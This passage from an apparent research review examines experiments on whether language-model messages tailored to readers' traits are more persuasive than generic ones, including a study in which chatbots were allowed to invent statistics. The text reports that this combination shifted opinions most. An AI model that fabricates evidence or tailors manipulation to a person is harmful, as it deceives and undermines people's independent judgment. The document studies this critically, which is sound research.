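A text that uses more techniques is not necessarily more persuasive, because techniques can have opposite effects. In the climate experiment, an appeal to authority raised agreement with false claims by 0.17 points, and name calling lowered it by the same amount. Suppose a generic text contains only an appeal to authority, and the personalised version adds name calling and loaded language. The number of distinct techniques rises from one to three, but if their effects add up, the total effect on agreement falls from +0.17 to −0.11 points. Bruns and colleagues tested each technique separately, so it is unknown whether the effects add up when techniques are combined.

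The 42% increase in AI-TRAITS therefore can't be converted into an increase in persuasion. The climate experiment included only 4 of the 11 techniques in that count, and of those four, only appeals to authority raised agreement with false claims. The other seven include flag waving, appeals to values and appeals to fear, and these experiments don't separately estimate the effects of those three in false stories.

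The technique count also leaves out the number of factual claims, which predicted persuasion well across both sets of Hackenburg's experiments. A calm text with 20 claims and no marked technique would score zero. If a model responded to a persona by replacing evidence with slogans and local pride, the technique count would rise and the number of claims would fall, and the text might well persuade fewer people.

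## Experiments that compare tailored with generic messages

Researchers test whether tailoring makes a text more persuasive by giving some readers a text written for people like them and others a text written for no particular audience, then comparing how far each group's beliefs move. Much of the best-known evidence comes from an easier test, which compares a text written for the reader with one written for someone else.

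### Matched, generic and mismatched versions

A three-arm experiment includes both comparisons. Readers in the matched arm get a text written for people like them, readers in the generic arm get one with no audience in mind, and readers in the mismatched arm get one written for a different audience. Suppose the wind chime story raises belief by these amounts on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Version | Rise in belief |
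|---|---|
| Matched | 5.5 |
| Generic | 5 |
| Mismatched | 3 |

The tailored text raises belief by 0.5 points more than the generic text, and the mismatched text does 2 points worse than the generic one. A study without the generic arm would report only the 2.5-point gap between the tailored and mismatched texts, which is five times the gain from tailoring. That gap would be the same if the generic text raised belief by 6 points, but tailoring would then have made the story less convincing.

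For a campaign deciding whether to personalise at all, the relevant figure is the 0.5-point advantage of matched texts over generic ones, because the campaign would otherwise send the generic text. If it has to guess who its readers are, the mismatched arm matters too. When it guesses correctly for a share p of readers, the average effect is 5.5p + 3(1 − p) points, which is higher than the generic text's 5 points only when p is above 80%.

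The three arms also separate the effect of tailored wording from the effect of fit. If each tailored text goes equally often to readers it suits and readers it doesn't, the matched and mismatched arms contain the same texts. Their average of 4.25 is how well the tailored wording works on readers in general, which is 0.75 below the generic text. Fit then adds or subtracts 1.25:

matched = 5 − 0.75 + 1.25 = 5.5

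mismatched = 5 − 0.75 − 1.25 = 3

### Donation appeals in three versions

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (April 2026) has all three arms and measures real donations. In two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans, each participant saw six short social media posts for six cancer charities. They could keep a ten-cent bonus or give some or all of it to the charities.

GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. In each set, one post was generic, one addressed the participant's own combination of age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one addressed the opposite combination. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would also see the post addressed to young, non-religious, left-leaning women. GPT-4.5 wrote its generic posts from the same prompt as the others, without the request to tailor them.

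Mismatched posts raised the least money in both experiments, but matched posts raised significantly more than generic ones only in the second. In the first, donors gave 3.8 percentage points more of their donations to matched posts than to mismatched ones (95% interval 0.3 to 7.3). The table shows the averages from the second experiment.

| Measure | Generic | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
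| Share of the bonus given to each post | 11.1% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Persuasiveness of human posts (1–7) | 4.40 | 4.53 | 4.44 |
| Persuasiveness of AI posts (1–7) | 4.94 | 4.93 | 4.55 |

Unlike in the wind chime example, donations were almost the same for mismatched and generic posts, so nearly all of the gap between matched and mismatched posts was a gain over the generic version. The gain was small (d = 0.12), worth about a quarter of a cent per post.

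The ratings of the AI posts follow that pattern. Matched posts scored 0.38 points higher than mismatched ones but no higher than generic ones. Without the generic posts for comparison, the higher ratings of matched posts would have looked like a benefit of personalisation. Tailored AI posts averaged 4.74, which was 0.20 below the generic ones, and a good match only made up that difference.

The researchers suggest that matched posts did better in the second experiment because the human writers knew their audience. In the first, 16 people with training in behavioural science had written for many different groups. In the second, 164 members of the public wrote for their own group and competed for a bonus. This can't explain any change for the AI posts, because both experiments used the same ones. The difference in donations between matched and generic AI posts was far from significant in the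 first experiment (p = 0.765) but nearly significant in the second (p = 0.059). Chance may therefore explain part of the difference between the experiments. The human posts alone did not show a significant advantage in donations either, so the finding depends on combining the human and AI posts.

Participants saw all six posts on one page, so they could easily compare a post aimed at people like them with one aimed at their opposites. The mismatched posts were also wrong about every trait, whereas real profiling errors would usually be milder. A mismatch might therefore weaken a message less in an ordinary news feed than it did in these ratings.

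### The split in earlier studies

Researchers had disagreed since 2024 about whether tailoring by language models makes messages more persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported gains from tailoring across four studies with 1,788 people. In the first study, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements for opposite personality types, such as outgoing and reserved people, and participants said which advertisement in each pair was more effective. More outgoing participants tended to favour the version written for outgoing people, with a standardised effect of 0.40 among 120 people and 0.29 among another 471. Matching on agreeableness made no significant difference in either group.

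Of the four studies by Matz and colleagues, only the fourth compared personalised messages with generic ones. For each of 297 people, ChatGPT wrote advertisements for a weekend in Rome and a pair of trainers, tailored to the person's most unusual trait, and the researchers compared these with advertisements from a plain prompt. In the first three studies, the alternative was usually a message that suited a different personality or set of values, although Matz and colleagues describe all four as showing that personalised messages have more influence than "non-personalized" ones.

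*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reports four studies of 440 to 804 people in the UK. Participants rated ten political advertisements from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated how closely each advertisement matched the reader's openness to experience. With advertisements rewritten by ChatGPT, each extra standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.03 points. The drop was 0.07 to 0.08 points for real Facebook advertisements and 0.01 points for ones rewritten by the older GPT-3, though the GPT-3 result may have been due to chance. The studies did not include a generic version of the advertisements.

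*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the most widely quoted result. In its experiment, 900 people debated a social or political question for about ten minutes with another person or with GPT-4. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a person without it (95% interval 26% to 161%).

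That 81% combines the effect of personalisation with the difference between GPT-4 and a human opponent, although *Tailored Truths* cites a figure of about 80% as the gain from personalisation alone. GPT-4 without the profile had 22% higher odds than the human baseline, a difference that may be due to chance. Dividing 1.81 by 1.22 gives 1.49, so the profile raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. This increase was only just significant (p = 0.04) and came from 150 debates with the profile and 150 without. Human debaters did no better with the profile than without it.

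In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) compared messages that GPT-4 wrote with and without microtargeting. They found the two equally persuasive, according to the summary in *Tailored Truths*. Teeny and Matz replied in the same journal that researchers should ask when generative AI improves personalised persuasion, rather than whether it does. In November 2026, Wei and colleagues still contrasted studies that report gains from personalisation with large studies that find it adds little over strong generic prompts.

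### Why the results differ

The studies differ in at least four ways that could affect the result: what the researchers compared the tailored text with, what they measured, what the profile contained and whether the reader could reply. The table shows the first three for the experiments whose designs are easiest to compare.

| Study | Compared with | Outcome | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, Studies 1–3 | Texts for other types of people | Ratings, willingness to pay | Personality, motivation, moral values or politics |
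| Simchon and colleagues | Texts that fit less well | Ratings | Openness |
| Salvi and colleagues | Generic debater | Change in agreement | Demographics and politics |
| *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* | Generic and mismatched texts | Donations, ratings | Demographics, politics and religiosity |

#### The comparison

The projected effect of tailoring depends heavily on which levels of match are compared. Simchon and colleagues estimate that moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000, while moving from the worst possible match to the best would persuade 11,405 more. Both figures count anyone whose rating passes the midpoint of the scale as persuaded, although the study did not measure whether anyone changed their opinion.

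*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) has a further problem with its comparison. Its tailoring experiment, first published in 2024, used GPT-3.5 to write one-line phone advertisements for people high in openness or in neuroticism, a tendency to worry. Among those who read the openness version, people high in openness rated the product 4.14 out of 5 and the others rated it 3.71. Among those who read the neuroticism version, people high in neuroticism gave slightly lower scores than the others.

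Those figures compare different people who read the same advertisement. People high in openness may like new phones more, whatever the advertisement says. Similarly, Matz and colleagues found that outgoing people were willing to pay more for an iPhone whichever version they read. To rule this out, the experiment would have to show that open people prefer the openness version by a larger margin than other people do. Even then, it could not show whether tailoring was worth the effort, because it had no generic advertisement for comparison.

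#### The outcome

Ratings may respond to tailoring more readily than spending does, but it isn't safe to assume that they always exaggerate its benefit. When Matz and colleagues gave each person only one version of a phone advertisement or a politician's speech, matched versions still received higher ratings, but they had no clear effect on how much people were willing to pay for the phone or donate to the politician. In the donation study, tailored AI posts were rated no higher than generic ones, but they produced a nearly significant gain in donations.

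In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 wrote texts on ten political issues for each participant, tailored to their demographics, politics and a value they had described. These texts moved attitudes no further than a neutral text (d = −0.01). The researchers did not preregister the study. They also did not test a generic persuasive text, so it is unclear whether the tailoring failed or GPT-4's texts were weak for some other reason.

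#### The profile

A long profile is not necessarily more useful than a short one. In early tests, Matz and colleagues found that ChatGPT worked through a full personality profile point by point instead of combining the traits, so they gave it only the most extreme trait. *Tailored Truths* cites work by Tappin and colleagues in which targeting on a few demographic traits was 70% more effective than sending everyone the single best message. That is a demanding comparison because the single best message was more effective than the other generic ones.

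#### Conversation

A debate gives a model several chances to use a profile, which might explain why Salvi and colleagues found a gain. But personalisation added less than half a point in the much larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so conversation alone does not guarantee a large benefit. A significant result from a small experiment is also more likely to be an overestimate, because a modest effect would probably not have reached significance.

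Reviews can't yet show which of these differences matters most. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between models and humans (g = 0.02, a measure similar to d). Only one study, the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, used personalisation, and the reviewers call the role of personalisation understudied. Part of the shortage comes from the review's inclusion rules, which admitted only studies that compared a model with people and would have excluded an experiment that compared only a model's tailored and generic texts.

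### Tests closer to disinformation

None of these experiments used personalised false news stories. The closest large test used the same kind of tailoring to correct false stories. In *MisinfoEval*, Gabriel, Lyu and colleagues (2024) showed Americans true and false headlines, each with a correct true-or-false label and a short explanation by GPT-4. Some explanations were generic, and others were written for a reader with a particular education, gender, race, age and political outlook.

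The researchers counted an explanation as matched if at least two of those five attributes were right for the reader, and none had more than three right. Participants rated how helpful the explanations were on a four-point scale:

| Explanation | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Matched | 2.90 |
| Generic | 2.71 |
| Mismatched | 2.61 |

Tailored explanations scored 0.19 points higher than the generic version. Matched explanations scored 0.29 points higher than mismatched ones, so a study without the generic version would have overstated the gain from tailoring by about half. Explanations with three correct attributes averaged 2.98, so closer matches might have shown a larger benefit.

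The accuracy results are harder to interpret. In a test with 157 people, those who saw matched explanations judged 85.9% of headlines correctly, compared with 76.7% in the other group. Gabriel and colleagues describe the other group's explanations as non-personalised in one place and mismatched in another. If they were mismatched, the difference of about nine points is weak evidence of how much matched explanations improve on generic ones. In an earlier phase of the project, people who read generic GPT-4 explanations reached 93.9% accuracy, higher than either group, but the phases used different participants and may not be comparable.

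#### Tailoring with invented statistics

*Tailored Truths*, from January 2025, comes closer to how a dishonest campaign might work, because some of its chatbots could make up evidence. Thirty-three people each debated GPT-4o mini four times and read two written arguments, all on different topics. The topics, such as space tourism and the rules for AI, were less partisan. The table shows how far opinions moved towards the model's side on a seven-point scale.

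| Version of the chatbot | Average shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.78 | 0.32 to 1.24 |
| Invented statistics allowed | 0.82 | 0.37 to 1.27 |
| Personalised | 0.48 | 0.01 to 0.94 |
| Personalised, with invented statistics | 1.15 | 0.69 to 1.60 |

The personalised chatbot had the smallest average effect. The researchers noticed that it used much of its reply to sympathise with the participant and restate their opinion, which left less room for facts. The combined version had the largest effect, perhaps because it could choose statistics to suit the person. The version without a profile sometimes chose unsuitable ones. In one debate, it cited the costs to companies when arguing against climate reporting rules with a participant who supported them.

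With so few people, all of these differences could be due to chance. Judging by the width of the intervals, an experiment with separate groups would need roughly 200 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between the generic and combined chatbots.

The combined version also worked differently from the rest. One copy of the model suggested how to approach the participant, another supplied statistics, and a third planned and wrote the reply. The extra planning might have helped even without a profile or invented numbers. A fairer test would give every version the same planning stage and vary only the profile and the permission to invent evidence.

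### What the tailored texts contained

To explain why tailoring worked, researchers also need to know how the tailored texts differed from the generic ones. Most of these experiments give few details about the differences, and none reports a count of the 23 standard persuasion techniques. The donation study compared 21 features, including emotional and moral language, but only between human-written and AI-written posts. Since the researchers already have the posts, they could compare the same features in tailored and generic ones.

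Simchon and colleagues used software to check whether the advertisements suited the intended personality. ChatGPT's versions for people high and low in openness differed by a d of 0.51, compared with 0.07 for GPT-3's. This may be why matching had a clearer effect with ChatGPT's advertisements, although the researchers then picked the ten most different pairs from each model for the experiments.

Gabriel and colleagues measured the length, readability and formality of the explanations. Generic explanations averaged 53 words, and those for each of six example audiences averaged 56 to 63. Most of the tailored explanations were also less formal and easier to read, but those for educated readers were not. Plain language alone probably doesn't explain why explanations matched to their readers were rated more helpful, because mismatched explanations came from the same tailored prompts and were rated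 below the generic ones.

In the most relevant comparison, Salvi and colleagues used LIWC to measure features such as analytical language, emotional tone and pronouns in the debates. The results for GPT-4 were very similar with and without the profile. If the profile did make GPT-4 more persuasive, the reason may be something that word counts don't measure, such as which argument it chose for which person.

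Even a reliable count of persuasion techniques could explain only part of the effect of tailoring. It might help explain why tailored texts do better or worse than generic ones. But when the same texts are matched to some readers and mismatched to others, both groups see the same average number of techniques, so the count can't explain why the texts work better on one group. To explain that difference, researchers would have to record which techniques each reader saw and test whether those techniques work better on some audiences than on others.
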